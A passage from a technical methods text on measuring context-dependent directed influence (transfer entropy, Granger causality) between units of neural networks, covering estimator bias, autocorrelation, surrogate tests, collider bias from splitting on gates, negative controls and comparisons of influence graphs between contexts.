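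With a 0/1 gate and all the product terms, this regression gives exactly the same slopes as separate regressions. It makes better use of the data when the gate is continuous, because all 100,000 rows contribute to estimating d, but it then assumes that the slope changes linearly with G. If the residual variance differs between strata, the usual standard errors are distorted, so the analyst should use standard errors that allow for unequal variance.

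### Binned and nearest-neighbour estimates

The simplest way to estimate conditional mutual information is to divide each variable into bins and count, but counting noise makes the estimate too high. If X has no influence and the cells are reasonably full, the standard first-order approximation to the bias is

bias ≈ (K_Y − 1)·(K_X − 1)·K_Z / 2N nats

where K_Y, K_X and K_Z are the numbers of bins for Y(t+1), X(t) and Y(t), and N is the number of independent rows. Eight bins each give 7 × 7 × 8 = 392 in the numerator. With 100,000 positions the bias is 0.003 bits, which an analyst could often ignore. In a stratum holding 5% of them it is 0.057 bits. Two strata of different sizes could therefore appear to differ when neither contains any influence.

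Using four bins per variable would cut the bias in the small stratum to 0.005 bits but lose detail about the link. Adding lags increases the bias sharply. With two lags of each unit and eight bins, the formula gives a bias of 4.1 bits for 5,000 rows, although a variable with eight bins has at most 3 bits of entropy. At that point, neither the bias approximation nor the estimate itself is reliable. The corresponding bias for a linear regression with one source lag is about 0.0001 bits, because the regression adds one free coefficient, while the binned estimate with one lag of each unit and eight bins adds 392 free parameters.

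Nearest-neighbour estimators adapt the size of the cells to the data. Runge (2017), in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*, describes one. For each row, the analyst finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the joint space of X(t), Y(t+1) and the conditions Z, which here means Y(t). The next step is to count the rows within that distance when looking only at Z, only at X and Z, and only at Y(t+1) and Z. The estimate is

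ψ(k) + average of [ ψ(n_Z) − ψ(n_XZ) − ψ(n_YZ) ]

where the n are the counts and ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm.

A larger k gives more bias and less variance. Runge recommends a k of 10% to 20% of the sample for testing, because variance matters more there. A k that large is poor for reporting the size of an influence, because cells that hold a fifth of the data smooth over most of its structure. In his simulations, with up to eight conditioning variables, the test's error rate stayed close to the nominal level even below 1,000 samples, where tests based on large-sample approximations did badly. The test is slow, however, because it repeats the estimate on many shuffled copies of the data.

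Neither estimator works well for very sparse units. The autoencoders that Luo and colleagues trained activate an average of 20 features per token out of 16,384, so the average feature fires on 0.12% of tokens. That gives about six events in a stratum of 5,000 positions, and the only real way to get more is to use more text. Sparse activations also mix exact zeros with continuous values, which creates ties in the distances. Runge breaks ties with a little random noise, and *Non-parametric Conditional Independence Testing for Mixed Continuous-Categorical Variables* (2023) compares estimators meant for such mixtures.

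### Averaging under a pooled model

A tempting shortcut is to fit one model to all the data and then average its results over the steps in a context. Transfer entropy is itself an average of a pointwise quantity,

log [ p(Y(t+1) | Y(t), X(t)) / p(Y(t+1) | Y(t)) ]

which is positive at steps where knowing X made the actual outcome more probable and negative where it made it less probable. Averaging this over a stratum takes no further fitting, so it works with very few rows. However, the probabilities still come from the pooled model, which mixes the contexts together. The table applies the shortcut to the invented cases from earlier, using a linear Gaussian model for the last one.

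| Case | Context | Re-estimated in the stratum (bits) | Pointwise average under the pooled model (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate that opens and closes | Open | 1 | 0.585 |
| Gate that opens and closes | Closed | 0 | −0.208 |
| Context that reverses the link | Either | 1 | 0 |
| Context that moves both units | Either | 0 | 0.208 |

In the first case, the pooled model assigns a 75% probability to the target matching the source. This is too low for open steps and too high for closed steps, which is why the value for closed steps is negative. In the reversing context, the pooled model's predictions do not depend on X, so evaluating it on a subset of steps cannot reveal X's influence.

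The pooled average measures how much X improves one fixed predictor on certain tokens. It equals the stratum's transfer entropy only if both probabilities also depend on the context C and the model fits well. Adding C only to the probability in the numerator would attribute to X information that comes from C.

The four estimators compare as follows for one lag of each unit.

| Estimator | Rows it fits | Main assumption | Typical failure |
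|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regressions | The stratum's | Linear within the stratum | Misses curved links |
| Regression with G·X(t) | All | Slope changes linearly with G | Misses links that peak at middle gate values |
| Binned or nearest-neighbour information | The stratum's | Cells small enough to be uniform | Large bias or long computation |
| Pointwise average, pooled model | All | The model already represents the context | Reports the pooled link in every context |

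### Coefficients that depend on the input

Another approach lets a neural network supply the regression coefficients at every step. Marcinkevics and Vogt introduced a model of this type in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks* (2021). With one lag, it amounts to

Y(t+1) = Σ_j ψ_j(x(t))·x_j(t) + noise

where x(t) contains all the recorded series and the network computes each coefficient ψ_j from them. A penalty discourages coefficients from changing sharply between neighbouring steps. To summarise a link, the method takes the median size of its coefficient over time. It also fits the time-reversed series, in which a real link should run the other way, as a check on which links to keep.

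Such a model can represent gating without strata if the gate is one of the recorded series or a function of them. However, the standard summary, the median coefficient, would often discard the gating, because the median for a link that is open on 10% of steps is close to 0. An analyst interested in contexts should therefore summarise ψ within each stratum. The smoothing penalty also suits gates that stay constant over long passages better than gates that flip from token to token. Finally, the coefficients are not unique. If Y(t+1) = G(t)·X(t), the model predicts equally well with a coefficient of G(t) on X(t), a coefficient of X(t) on G(t), or half of each, so the coefficients alone can't identify which unit is the gate.

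*UnCLe* (Bi, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes Marcinkevics and Vogt's model as the only neural Granger method it reviews that can produce time-varying graphs. Its own method trains one prediction network, then randomly reorders one series in time and records how much the error for each other series rises at each step, clipping negative changes to 0. This is close to averaging under a pooled model, and the clipping adds its own bias. For the gate that opens and closes, with bits of −1 and +1 and a predictor that doesn't see the gate, the mean clipped increase in error is 1 on open steps and 0.5 on closed steps, where it would be 0 without clipping.

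*From Causal Discovery to Dynamic Causal Inference in Neural Time Series* (2026) first learns a fixed graph and then lets a strength parameter for each node drift smoothly over time, using only past observations. A node's outgoing links therefore all strengthen and weaken together. This could model a gate on all of a unit's outputs, but not an attention weight on a single path.

### How long activations persist

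The discussion of sample size so far assumed independent rows. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, and recent work on language models suggests that the problem grows with depth.

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured the average dot product between a layer's standardised activations at two positions, as a function of the distance between them. It used five models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters. The sum of this autocorrelation over distances rose more or less steadily from layer to layer. The median number of consecutive tokens on which a sparse-autoencoder feature stayed active also rose, but it tended to level off or dip in the last quarter of the layers.

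A feature that is often active will have long runs by chance. To test whether this explained the growth of run length with depth, Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the positions within each sequence, which preserves how often each feature is active but destroys the order. The growth largely disappeared, so frequency doesn't explain it. They also removed one persistent feature from the activations during its runs, which lowered the average autocorrelation there by 3% to 13%. Removing a feature that was active but short-lived lowered it by at most 0.7%.

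The component that survived the shuffling was shared by the whole sequence, and subtracting each sequence's mean activation removes it. This subtraction also helps in estimating influence, because topic and style are common causes that often last for a whole document. However, the mean includes later tokens, so subtracting it creates a slight negative correlation between positions. For independent values, this correlation is −1/(L − 1) in a document of L tokens, or −0.053 for 20 tokens and −0.001 for 1,000.

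Persistence also differs between features in the same layer. Luo and colleagues found that ordinary autoencoder features decay at widely varying rates. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) assume that features for meaning stay steady over adjacent tokens while features for syntax fluctuate. Their training objective rewards designated high-level features for staying similar from one token to the next. After training, these features grouped tokens by subject matter, while the others grouped them more by part of speech.

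Both papers propose autoencoders that build in persistence, which matters when using their features as X and Y. In Luo and colleagues' design, each feature's state is λ times its previous state plus (1 − λ) times its new activation. A high λ creates autocorrelation in the states even if the activations have none.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that the autocorrelation of activations also changes with position in the sequence, and that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. If code tends to come late in the documents and prose early, a difference between the two strata may reflect position. The analyst can restrict both strata to the same range of positions or include position as a predictor.

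### The effective sample

When two series both change slowly, a chance resemblance at one step tends to last for many steps, so large accidental correlations are common. The usual correction replaces N with an effective sample size, approximately

N_eff = N / (1 + 2·Σ r_X(u)·r_Y(u))

where r_X(u) and r_Y(u) are the autocorrelations at distance u. Suppose that both fall by a tenth with every token, from 0.9 to 0.81 and so on. The divisor is then 9.5, and 100,000 positions are worth about 10,500 independent ones.

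The spacing of the rows in a stratum matters as much as their number. If 5,000 rows come from one continuous stretch, they provide about as much evidence as 525 independent rows, compared with about 3,500 if they are a random 5% of 100,000 positions, because most of the randomly chosen rows are far apart. Scattered gate openings therefore provide more evidence per row than a few long passages.

Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, extended this correction to Granger causality, where it uses the autocorrelations of the residuals left after conditioning. They simulated pairs of independent series with 512 observations and smoothed them with filters to raise the autocorrelation. At a nominal 5% level, ordinary tests of mutual information gave false positives in over 15% of trials with the strongest filters.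 In brain scans, the common chi-squared test had false-positive rates above 80% for mutual information and 65% for Granger causality. The false-positive rates of their corrected tests stayed near 5%.

More data did not improve the ordinary tests of mutual information, because N_eff remains the same fraction of N. It did improve the tests of Granger causality, because a regression on the target's past removes most of the target's autocorrelation when the sample is large enough. But Cliff and colleagues chose the number of lags from the data. With one lag and a target that has both fast and slow components, the residuals remain autocorrelated however much text the analyst adds. Lengthening the source's history also raised the false-positive rate of the uncorrected tests.

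The corrected tests assume linear Gaussian series whose statistics don't change over time, and Lubana and colleagues' results conflict with the last assumption. It seems wiser to use N_eff as a rough warning of how few effectively independent samples there are, and to test significance with surrogate data.

### Surrogates within strata and within documents

A good surrogate removes the influence of X and preserves everything else that affects the estimate, including the relation between X(t) and Y(t), the context, and the order of tokens within each document.

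The first two requirements lead to shuffling within groups. *Analysis of Conditional Randomisation and Permutation schemes* (2022) describes permuting the values of X only among samples that share the same value of a discrete condition. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this works because, if X and Y are independent within a group, all pairings of their values in that group are equally likely. For transfer entropy, the condition includes the target's past, so a group consists of rows with the same context and the same bin of Y(t). The p-value is the share of surrogates whose estimate is at least as large as the real one.

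Shuffling across the whole stratum would also break the relation between X(t) and Y(t). Runge found that permuting too widely makes the surrogate values too low and causes false positives. For continuous conditions, he exchanges each value of X only among its 5 to 10 nearest neighbours. With three or fewer, the surrogates stay too similar to the data and the test loses power. Conditioning can also be too fine. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) proves an upper bound on the power of any valid test when samples rarely share values of the condition. Shared values quickly become rare when the condition combines a continuous gate with several lags.

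Shuffled copies also reproduce the counting bias. In the example with 5,000 independent rows and eight bins, estimates from the shuffled copies would average about 0.057 bits and vary by only about 0.004 bits, so subtracting their average recovers even a fairly small influence.

The remaining requirement is to preserve the order within documents, which these shuffles destroy. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* assumes independent samples, and *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) warns that samples taken by sliding a window along an autocorrelated series inflate false positives. For transfer entropy, *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (2017) notes that a permutation test may give false positives if the source is autocorrelated, even when conditioning on the target's past leaves the target's remainder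 independent over time. It lists adjusted degrees of freedom, filtering the series beforehand, and shuffling in blocks as typical remedies. Cliff and colleagues found that filtering beforehand failed to control false positives in almost all their cases.

For long passages, the analyst can swap blocks of consecutive rows between documents, provided the blocks belong to the same stratum and start with similar values of Y(t). The blocks should be longer than the autocorrelation lasts. Swapping blocks is impractical for a gate that opens on scattered tokens, because the kept rows of two documents rarely line up.

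One method for regressions handles both layouts. Within the stratum, it regresses X(t) on Y(t) and keeps the residual, which is the part of the source that the target's past does not predict. For each document independently, it then reverses the sign of the whole residual series with probability 1/2, before recomputing F across the documents. The reversal preserves the order, the autocorrelation and the stratum, but removes any consistent relation with the target. The method requires many independent documents, none of which dominates the total. Five documents allow only 16 distinct results, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, however many tokens they contain.

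An analyst can check any of these tests by running it with source series from unrelated documents, matched by position and context. These series cannot influence the target, so about 5% of the results should be significant at the 5% level. A much higher rate means the surrogates have lost some of the persistence in the data.

Repeating the analysis on held-out documents also checks the size of an effect. The analyst fits both regressions on the original documents and computes the log ratio of their errors on the held-out ones. This log ratio can fall below 0 when X does not help, unlike an F computed on the data used for fitting, so the upward bias disappears.

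## Checking for selection bias and correcting it

Surrogates and held-out documents protect against chance findings but not against collider bias. When splitting on a gate creates a false causal link, the statistical dependence within the stratum is real, so it reappears in every new set of documents. To detect or remove the false link, an analyst needs to know how the gate relates to the source and the target.

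### The adaptive rule

Günther and colleagues built their method on the PC algorithm, a standard way to recover a causal graph from observations. PC starts with a link between every pair of variables. It deletes a link if it finds a separating set, a set of other variables that makes the pair independent. The usual way to get a graph for one context is to run PC on only that context's rows, which is called masking. Masking conditions on the context variable in every test, so it creates false links whenever that variable is a collider.

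The adaptive version decides separately for each test whether to use the context:

1. Choose one value of the context variable C and start with all possible links.
2. Take a pair of variables and a candidate separating set, beginning with the empty set.
3. If the set does not contain C, test the pair for independence on the pooled data.
4. If the set contains C, test the pair only on rows from the chosen context, given the other members of the set.
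5. Delete the link if the pair is independent.
6. Continue with larger sets, then repeat everything for the next value of C.

This works because a context variable changes only the links into the variables it feeds, while selection bias creates links only among the variables that feed it. If the graph has no cycles, no target can be in both groups.

Conditioning on Y's direct causes is enough to delete a false link into Y. If C is one of those causes, Y is downstream of C, and the test can safely use a single context. Otherwise, C does not change how Y responds to its causes, so the pooled test loses nothing, avoids selection bias and uses more rows. The algorithm also tries many unsuitable conditioning sets, but these do no harm as long as they never make two linked variables look independent.

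In the example where a gate is open only if X(t) and Y(t+1) are both 1, X and Y test as independent in the pooled data, so the algorithm deletes the link between them before it reaches the split that would have created a false link.

### What the rule assumes

The proof requires four main assumptions, and neural networks satisfy some of them better than others.

**No hidden common causes.** Let U be the incoming token's contribution to a unit, independent of X, and let

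Y(t+1) = G·X(t) + U + noise

where the gate G is 1 if X(t) + U > 0 and 0 otherwise, and X, U and the noise are standard normal. The true slope of X is 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed. The gate feeds the target, so the rule correctly splits on it. But if the analyst has not recorded U, the slopes come out as 0.53 and −0.47, and the algorithm keeps a link in the closed context that does not exist.

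Context sufficiency requires that the recorded context variable itself switches the links. Otherwise a link may disappear only because its source stays within a range where it has no effect. Günther and colleagues show that deleting the link still describes the data correctly in that case, but no longer implies a change in the mechanism. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (Rabel, Günther and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a link seems to change with the context but the context variable feeds neither end, the context cannot have switched it. The network's code shows whether the context variable feeds either end.

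The **acyclicity** condition rules out cycles within a context and cycles that pass through the causes of C. A link may reverse direction between contexts, but the proof does not cover longer cycles. A network meets this condition if the analyst labels each value by layer and token position, because the computation then runs only forwards.

**Faithfulness** means that every independence in the data must reflect the absence of an open path in the graph. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists XOR-type links and deterministic relations among the things that break it, and gates can produce both.

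Determinism is the harder problem. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is an exact function of X. Once X is known, Y adds nothing about Z, so PC deletes the true link from Y to Z. A gate is an exact function of its inputs, so PC could delete its link to the target in the same way. The first and last assumptions are therefore hard to satisfy together, because recording more inputs leaves fewer hidden causes but brings the gate closer to being an exact function of the recorded variables.

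The table applies the rule to the five invented systems from the discussion of colliders, assuming that data is unlimited and that the analyst supplies the gate's links.

| System | Real link from X to Y? | Link that the rule reports |
|---|---|---|
| Y copies X when an independent gate is open | Only when open | Only when open |
| Y is X XOR an independent gate | Yes | None |
| Y copies a hidden input U, and G is X XOR U | No | None |
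| G is X AND the next value of Y | No | None |
| Y copies X, and G also copies X | Yes | None |

The rule avoids both false links but misses two real ones. In the last system, splitting on G leaves X constant, so X and Y look independent. The analyst can prevent this by allowing only inputs of the target in the separating set, which excludes G. In the XOR system, the pooled test deletes the link before any split. The analyst can justify ignoring the pooled test here because the code shows that the gate feeds the target and shares no inputs with the source.

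### How the rule performed

Günther and colleagues tested the algorithm on random linear systems of eight variables with a link density of 0.4, repeating each experiment 100 times. They turned one variable into a context variable and removed links in particular contexts. They compared the algorithm with masking, PC on the pooled data, and a baseline that kept only the links found by both. With unlimited data, this baseline also gives the correct graph, but it requires more tests and tends to do worse on small samples.

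The results depended on what the algorithm knew about the context variable:

- When it knew which variables the context variable feeds, the adaptive method had the best combination of real links found and false links avoided.
- When it knew all the context variable's links, masking found the most real links but also the most false ones, and the adaptive method came second in real links found.
- When it knew none of them, false links increased sharply for both the adaptive method and the intersection baseline. Günther and colleagues concede that their method then had difficulty clearly beating pooling or keeping up with the baseline.

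They attribute the weak results mainly to the independence test. If Y = C·X + noise, with X and the noise both standard normal, Y has mean 0 in both contexts and only its variance changes, from 1 to 2. A test based on correlation therefore misses the link from C to Y, so the algorithm never splits by context for this target and returns the ordinary pooled answer. A smaller experiment with a more flexible test produced fewer false links for every method.

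Someone analyzing a neural network can read the gate's links from the code, so only the first two results are relevant. But the simulated systems had at most 12 variables, linear relations within each context and no hidden common causes. A network layer has hundreds or thousands of units, all driven by the same text.

The adaptive rule does have an advantage over masking when there are many gates. Masking must repeat every test for each combination of gate values. The adaptive rule splits only on gates linked to the pair it is testing, so its computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of gates.

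### Extensions to time series

The published algorithm does not handle time series. Günther and colleagues expect that it could, but warn that selection bias is a serious problem when the context variable interacts with other variables within the same time step. A gate and a target at t+1 in a neural network interact this way.

Rabel and Runge's later framework does work on time series. In a preliminary test with ten series and two changing links, its best version found half of the changing links, and 90% of the links it marked as changing did change. But the contexts in that test were stretches of time, not the values of a variable inside the system. For contexts defined by such a variable, Rabel and Runge suggest either testing only pairs that are definitely not causes of the context variable or adapting the earlier rule, but they have implemented neither.

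Other work infers hidden states from the series. *Causal Discovery from Conditionally Stationary Time Series* (Balsells Rodas, Tu and Kjellström, 2021) allows the state to depend on the observed variables, as a gate does, and recovers the correct dependencies in two synthetic settings. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (Zan, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) alternates between dividing a series into regimes and estimating a graph for each. There appears to be no published version of the adaptive rule for lagged influence, so applying it to Granger causality or transfer entropy relies on the reasoning behind the rule, not on a tested method.

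### What known wiring adds

It is often impossible to tell from data alone whether selection has created a link. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) finds that no method based on independence tests can identify causal relations among only three variables when selection bias is possible. For longer sequences, *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* gives a condition under which observations alone reveal how selection operated. The task is easier for someone analyzing a neural network, because the code shows which inputs the gate receives.

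There are three ways to use this knowledge, each for a different question. The table applies them to the example above, where the gate opens when X + U > 0 and the pooled slope of X is 0.50.

| Analysis | Slope, gate open or U positive | Slope, gate closed or U negative |
|---|---|---|
| Split on the gate | 0.53 | −0.47 |
| Split on the gate and add U as a predictor | 1 | 0 |
| Split on the sign of U instead | 0.59 | 0.41 |
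| Set the gate's value at every step | 1 | 0 |

#### Adding the gate's other inputs

Adding U to both regressions blocks the path from X through the gate and U to the target. The estimate then measures how much X helps to predict Y among the steps where the gate was open, given the gate's other inputs. When every input to the gate is a predictor, the choice of stratum depends only on predictors, so it does not bias the slope if the regression has the right form.

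If the target depends on U² but the regression includes only U, some bias returns, as in the earlier example with a squared term.

Leaving out even one input can also bias the estimate more than one might expect. In the earlier example of a gate with ten inputs, where the target is the sum of the nine other than X, the false slope of X is −0.61 when the regression includes none of the nine and still −0.15 when it includes eight. Including most of the inputs strengthens the dependence between X and the one left out.

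An LSTM sums all contributions to a cell's new content before applying the nonlinearity, so the analyst can add the total contribution of everything except X as one predictor instead of adding every input separately. This blocks every route through the new content, but routes through the forget gate need their own predictors. If the analyst keeps adding predictors, Y eventually becomes an exact function of them and X. The estimate then only restates the layer's equation, which the analyst could have read from the weights.

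The gate itself still needs coarse strata. As in the earlier sigmoid example, its exact value and U together determine X, so conditioning on both would hide even a strong link.

#### Splitting on an upstream input

The analyst can instead split on a gate input that X does not affect, such as the incoming token's contribution. This avoids the collider and keeps the full range of X in both strata. In the example, the slopes of 0.59 and 0.41 correctly describe the average link for each kind of token, but not the link for an open and a closed gate, because the gate is still open on a quarter of the steps where U is negative.

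The result may also not hold for other text. *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* (2020) describes a selection bias that needs no collider and arises when a variable both changes the strength of an effect and influences which samples enter the analysis. A corpus with more tokens of one kind can therefore give a different average slope even though the network is the same. This bias can distort the estimated strength of a link, but it cannot create a link if X has no effect anywhere, because then there is no strength to vary.

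With generated text, the incoming token is not a safe substitute for the gate, because X(t) influences it.

#### Setting the gate

An analyst with access to the network can overwrite the gate with a chosen value and recompute the target. The gate's inputs then no longer affect its value, so the value carries no information about them. The analyst can then estimate what the link would be if the gate were open, whether or not the network would have opened it.

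Günther and colleagues use a similar idea in their proofs. They compare the observed system with the one the same random inputs would have produced if the context had been set to a fixed value. For a network, the random inputs are the texts. Setting the gate changes nothing on steps where it already had the chosen value.

The analyst must therefore set the gate on all steps or on a random sample of them, because setting it only within a stratum keeps the original bias. In the example, if the analyst closes the gate only on steps where it was open, the slope of X is −0.47 even though the link is off. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) warns that this problem is common in experiments whose subjects were selected beforehand, such as drug trials that enrol only patients with the relevant disease. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* gives a similar example from genetics, where an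 experiment mostly captures the fittest cells. This selection creates false correlations between genes, which remain even after researchers knock one of them out.

Setting a gate can also push the network into states that it never reaches by itself. In a recurrent network, setting the gate at every earlier token changes X(t) and Y(t) as well, so it is better to set it only at t+1. Raising one attention weight requires either lowering the others or letting the weights sum to more than 1.

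This correction removes only the bias that comes from the gate. The text still drives both units, so it can create a link between them at any gate value. Someone who can overwrite the gate can usually overwrite X too, and overwriting both directly measures the effect of X at that gate setting.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a pair of variables that cannot influence each other but should be subject to the same bias as the pair under study. If an analysis finds influence between the control variables, something other than influence produced the result.

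Transformers provide many such pairs, because attention carries information only upwards through the layers. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) point out in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* that information can reach lower layers only through the generated token. When the text is supplied rather than generated, layer 9 at token t therefore cannot affect layer 4 at token t+1.

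Suppose no signal can pass from a source to a target, and the pooled estimate for the pair is close to 0, but a clear influence appears when the data are split by gate value. The split itself probably created that apparent influence.

#### Choosing the control pair

Only some impossible pairs make useful controls. In *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies*, Gkatzionis, Davey Smith and Tilling (2026) examined how to choose control outcomes for studies that use genetic variants to estimate the effects of traits such as body weight. They require that no path connects the genetic variant to the control outcome in the full population, and that selection opens one. The most important condition is that the control outcome is related to the hidden causes shared by the exposure and the real outcome, while whether it affects selection matters less.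 Using sex and natural hair colour as controls in the UK Biobank, a large health database, they found selection bias in analyses of alcohol consumption, body mass index and education.

If the data are split by an attention weight in layer 6, and the source X is in the state that enters that layer at token t, a good control target is a unit in the state that enters the same layer at token t+1. X cannot affect this unit, but both X and the unit help set the weight, so splitting the data by the weight can make them dependent. The unit also feeds the layer's output, which contains the main target.

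U is the control target in the running example. The slope of U on X is 0 in the pooled data and −0.47 in both strata. The −0.47 slope equals the error in the main estimates, which were 0.53 instead of 1 and −0.47 instead of 0. The match is exact only because U enters the main target with a coefficient of 1.

By contrast, a source in layer 9 would be a poor control for a gate in layer 6 because it does not feed that gate. It would suit a gate in layer 10, which can read layer 9 at token t through attention. Source series from unrelated documents are useful for checking surrogates but can't be used to detect selection bias, since they don't feed the gate either.

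Stacked LSTMs have similar pairs if each layer receives input only from its own past and the layer below. A single recurrent layer generally has none, because every unit's output at t can affect every unit at t+1.

#### Reading the result

*Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to specify the source and direction of the expected bias in advance, which the network's weights make possible. Conditioning on a gate that adds two positively weighted inputs should make the inputs negatively related in both strata. Conditioning on an attention score that multiplies them should make the relation positive in one stratum and negative in the other. A different pattern suggests that the relation has another cause.

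The pooled estimate for a control pair will often be above 0, because the text drives both units. The analyst can use one set of documents to find control pairs with a pooled estimate near 0, then run the comparison on another set. Influence that appears after splitting still does not prove that there is a collider. Two units might both follow the topic, but move together in one stratum and in opposite directions in the other, so that the two relationships cancel in the pooled estimate. In either case, the stratum estimate shows influence that the network cannot carry, and the split needs correcting before anyone relies on it for other pairs.

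#### When the model writes the text

In generated text, layer 9 at token t can affect layer 4 at token t+1 through the generated token. Tirosh and colleagues call this channel narrow because one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. That is still far more than the fractions of a bit that transfer entropy often finds between two units, so influence in the control pair may be real. Conditioning on the token would block this route, but the token is also a collider.

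In some architectures, the control fails even with supplied text. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, proposed a transformer whose lowest layer at each step can read the highest layer from earlier steps. Tirosh and colleagues feed a shortened version of the model's output probabilities back into the input at the next step. Their model can also read a prompt in a single pass without this feedback, and the control remains valid for the prompt.

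#### What a passed control leaves open

A control can pass even when the main estimate is badly biased. In the example with ten gate inputs, the split gives X a correlation of −0.068 with each of the other inputs and −0.30 with their sum. Suppose the control target is one of those inputs and the main target is their sum. With 500 effectively independent rows, a test at the 5% level would miss the control's bias about two times in three, although the bias in the main estimate is nearly seven standard errors.

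*Negative controls* warns that a negative control result near zero may hide biases that cancel each other, and that a biased control does not always mean the main estimate is biased. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* adds that these controls generally do not isolate one kind of bias.

A negative control also cannot detect selection that only changes the average strength of a real link. Gkatzionis and colleagues note that this bias requires an effect that varies, and a negative control has no effect by design. Passing a control test is more informative if the analyst uses several control targets with different weights into the gate, including some whose expected bias is at least as large as the main target's.

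## Comparing influence graphs between contexts

A context-specific influence graph is the set of source-to-target links estimated for one value of the context variable, such as computer code or prose. Analysts compare these graphs to find which links changed between contexts. Selection bias can add false links to either graph, but two graphs can differ even when neither contains a false link and the network's equations are the same in both contexts.

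### What a missing link can mean

Suppose a link from X to Y appears in code but not in prose. A gate may close the path in prose, or X may never take the values in prose at which it affects Y, which is the support problem described earlier. To distinguish these cases, Günther and colleagues define three graphs from the system's equations. Each graph contains a link if changing the source changes the target over a certain range of values. The table shows these graphs for the two systems discussed earlier, one with a gate R and one in which T rarely exceeds the threshold T₀ when R is 0.

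| Graph | Equations | Values considered | Gate: Y = R·g(T) + noise, at R = 0 | Threshold: Y = max(T, T₀) + noise, at R = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Original | All data | Link | Link |
| Physical | R fixed at 0 | All data | No link | Link |
| Descriptive | R fixed at 0 | Only those that occur when R is 0 | No link | No link |

Every link in the descriptive graph is also in the physical graph, and every link in the physical graph is also in the union graph. Günther and colleagues argue that none of the three is the single correct graph to learn. The descriptive graph is enough for fitting a predictive model to prose, but claiming that the network switches a link off in prose requires the physical graph.

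The three graphs are defined from the equations, not from dependences in the data, so none of them contains links from selection bias. A graph estimated from the rows of one stratum therefore may not match any of them. If the context variable might not be what switches the links, even the adaptive algorithm guarantees only a graph between the descriptive and the physical one.

Günther and colleagues also describe a source that stops varying. Solar power is constant at night, so nothing in the night-time data depends on it, and all its outgoing links vanish. A unit that outputs exactly 0 throughout prose would behave the same way. If every link from one source disappears in a context, the analyst should first check whether the source still varies there. A gate on the path is a more plausible explanation when only one of the source's links disappears.

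An analyst with access to the network can also record values of X while it processes code, insert them while it processes prose, and see whether Y changes. If Y changes, the link belongs in the physical graph for prose, even though it does not appear in the prose data.

### Seven graphs from one set of connections

In *Model-Free Reconstruction of Excitatory Neuronal Connectivity from Calcium Imaging Signals* (2012), Stetter, Battaglia and colleagues compared graphs from different states of a network whose wiring they knew. They simulated an hour of activity in 100 excitatory neurons, with about 12% of the possible connections present. They converted the spikes into the fluorescence that a camera would record from living neurons containing a calcium-sensitive dye. Like real cultures, the simulated network alternated between quiet periods and bursts in which many neurons fired together.

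Stetter and colleagues used the fluorescence averaged over all the neurons as the context variable. They divided its range into seven intervals of equal width and computed the transfer entropy for every ordered pair of neurons in each interval. To score an interval, they lowered the threshold for accepting a link until 10% of the unconnected pairs passed, then calculated the share of real connections that also passed. With a random ranking, this share would be 10%.

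| Mean fluorescence | Real connections found, all data | Result with equal sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| I (lowest) | About 70% | Almost down to chance |
| II | About 45% | Best of the seven |
| III and IV | About 45% | Lower than II |
| V | Sharply lower | Lower still |
| VI and VII (highest) | About 10%, which is chance | Chance |

The lowest interval had about a hundred times as many data points as the highest. When Stetter and colleagues reran the analysis with every interval cut to the size of the highest, interval II was the most informative. The lowest interval had therefore ranked first earlier because it had more data. Its signals were mostly noise, but there were enough of them to reveal the connections.

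Stetter and colleagues attribute the failure at high fluorescence to synchrony. During a burst, a local event can precede activity anywhere in the network, so the estimates reflect the collective burst more than individual synapses. Interval VI stayed at chance even with all its data, which supports this explanation. Interval VII had the same small sample in both runs, so the comparison can't show whether more data would have helped there.

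The simulated synapses did not change between intervals, so all the differences between the seven graphs came from the activity and the estimation. Keeping a fixed share of links can also hide a failed estimate. Stetter and colleagues kept the strongest 10% of links in each interval, or about 990 of 9,900 possible links. This rule gives 990 links even if the ranking is random, and two random graphs would share about 99 of them. An analyst should therefore compare the overlap between such graphs with the 10% expected by chance.

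Stetter and colleagues' final method used all the data below a cut-off just above the noise of the quiet periods, which combines intervals I and II. The method found up to 75% of the connections in networks where clustering did not depend on distance, and typically 60% where nearby neurons were more likely to connect. With the recording shortened to half an hour, it still found about 70%, but with six minutes it found only about 30%. Similarly, the graph for a context that covers a tenth of a corpus could miss many links just because there is less data.

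Two features of the study limit the comparison with lagged influence in a neural network. Stetter and colleagues allowed for a source influencing a target within the same camera frame, because neurons interact faster than the camera records. With neither this change nor the restriction to quiet periods, transfer entropy did worse than chance, and only the two together improved it greatly. They also found a similar dependence on the network's state in living cultures, but could not score those graphs because the wiring was unknown.

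### An average over all the units is a collider

The average fluorescence tracks the bursts, which drive all the neurons at once, so conditioning on it removes the false relation that the bursts create between the source and the target. However, the source and the target both contribute to the average, which makes it an endogenous context variable and a collider. Conditioning on it therefore also creates a false relation between them.

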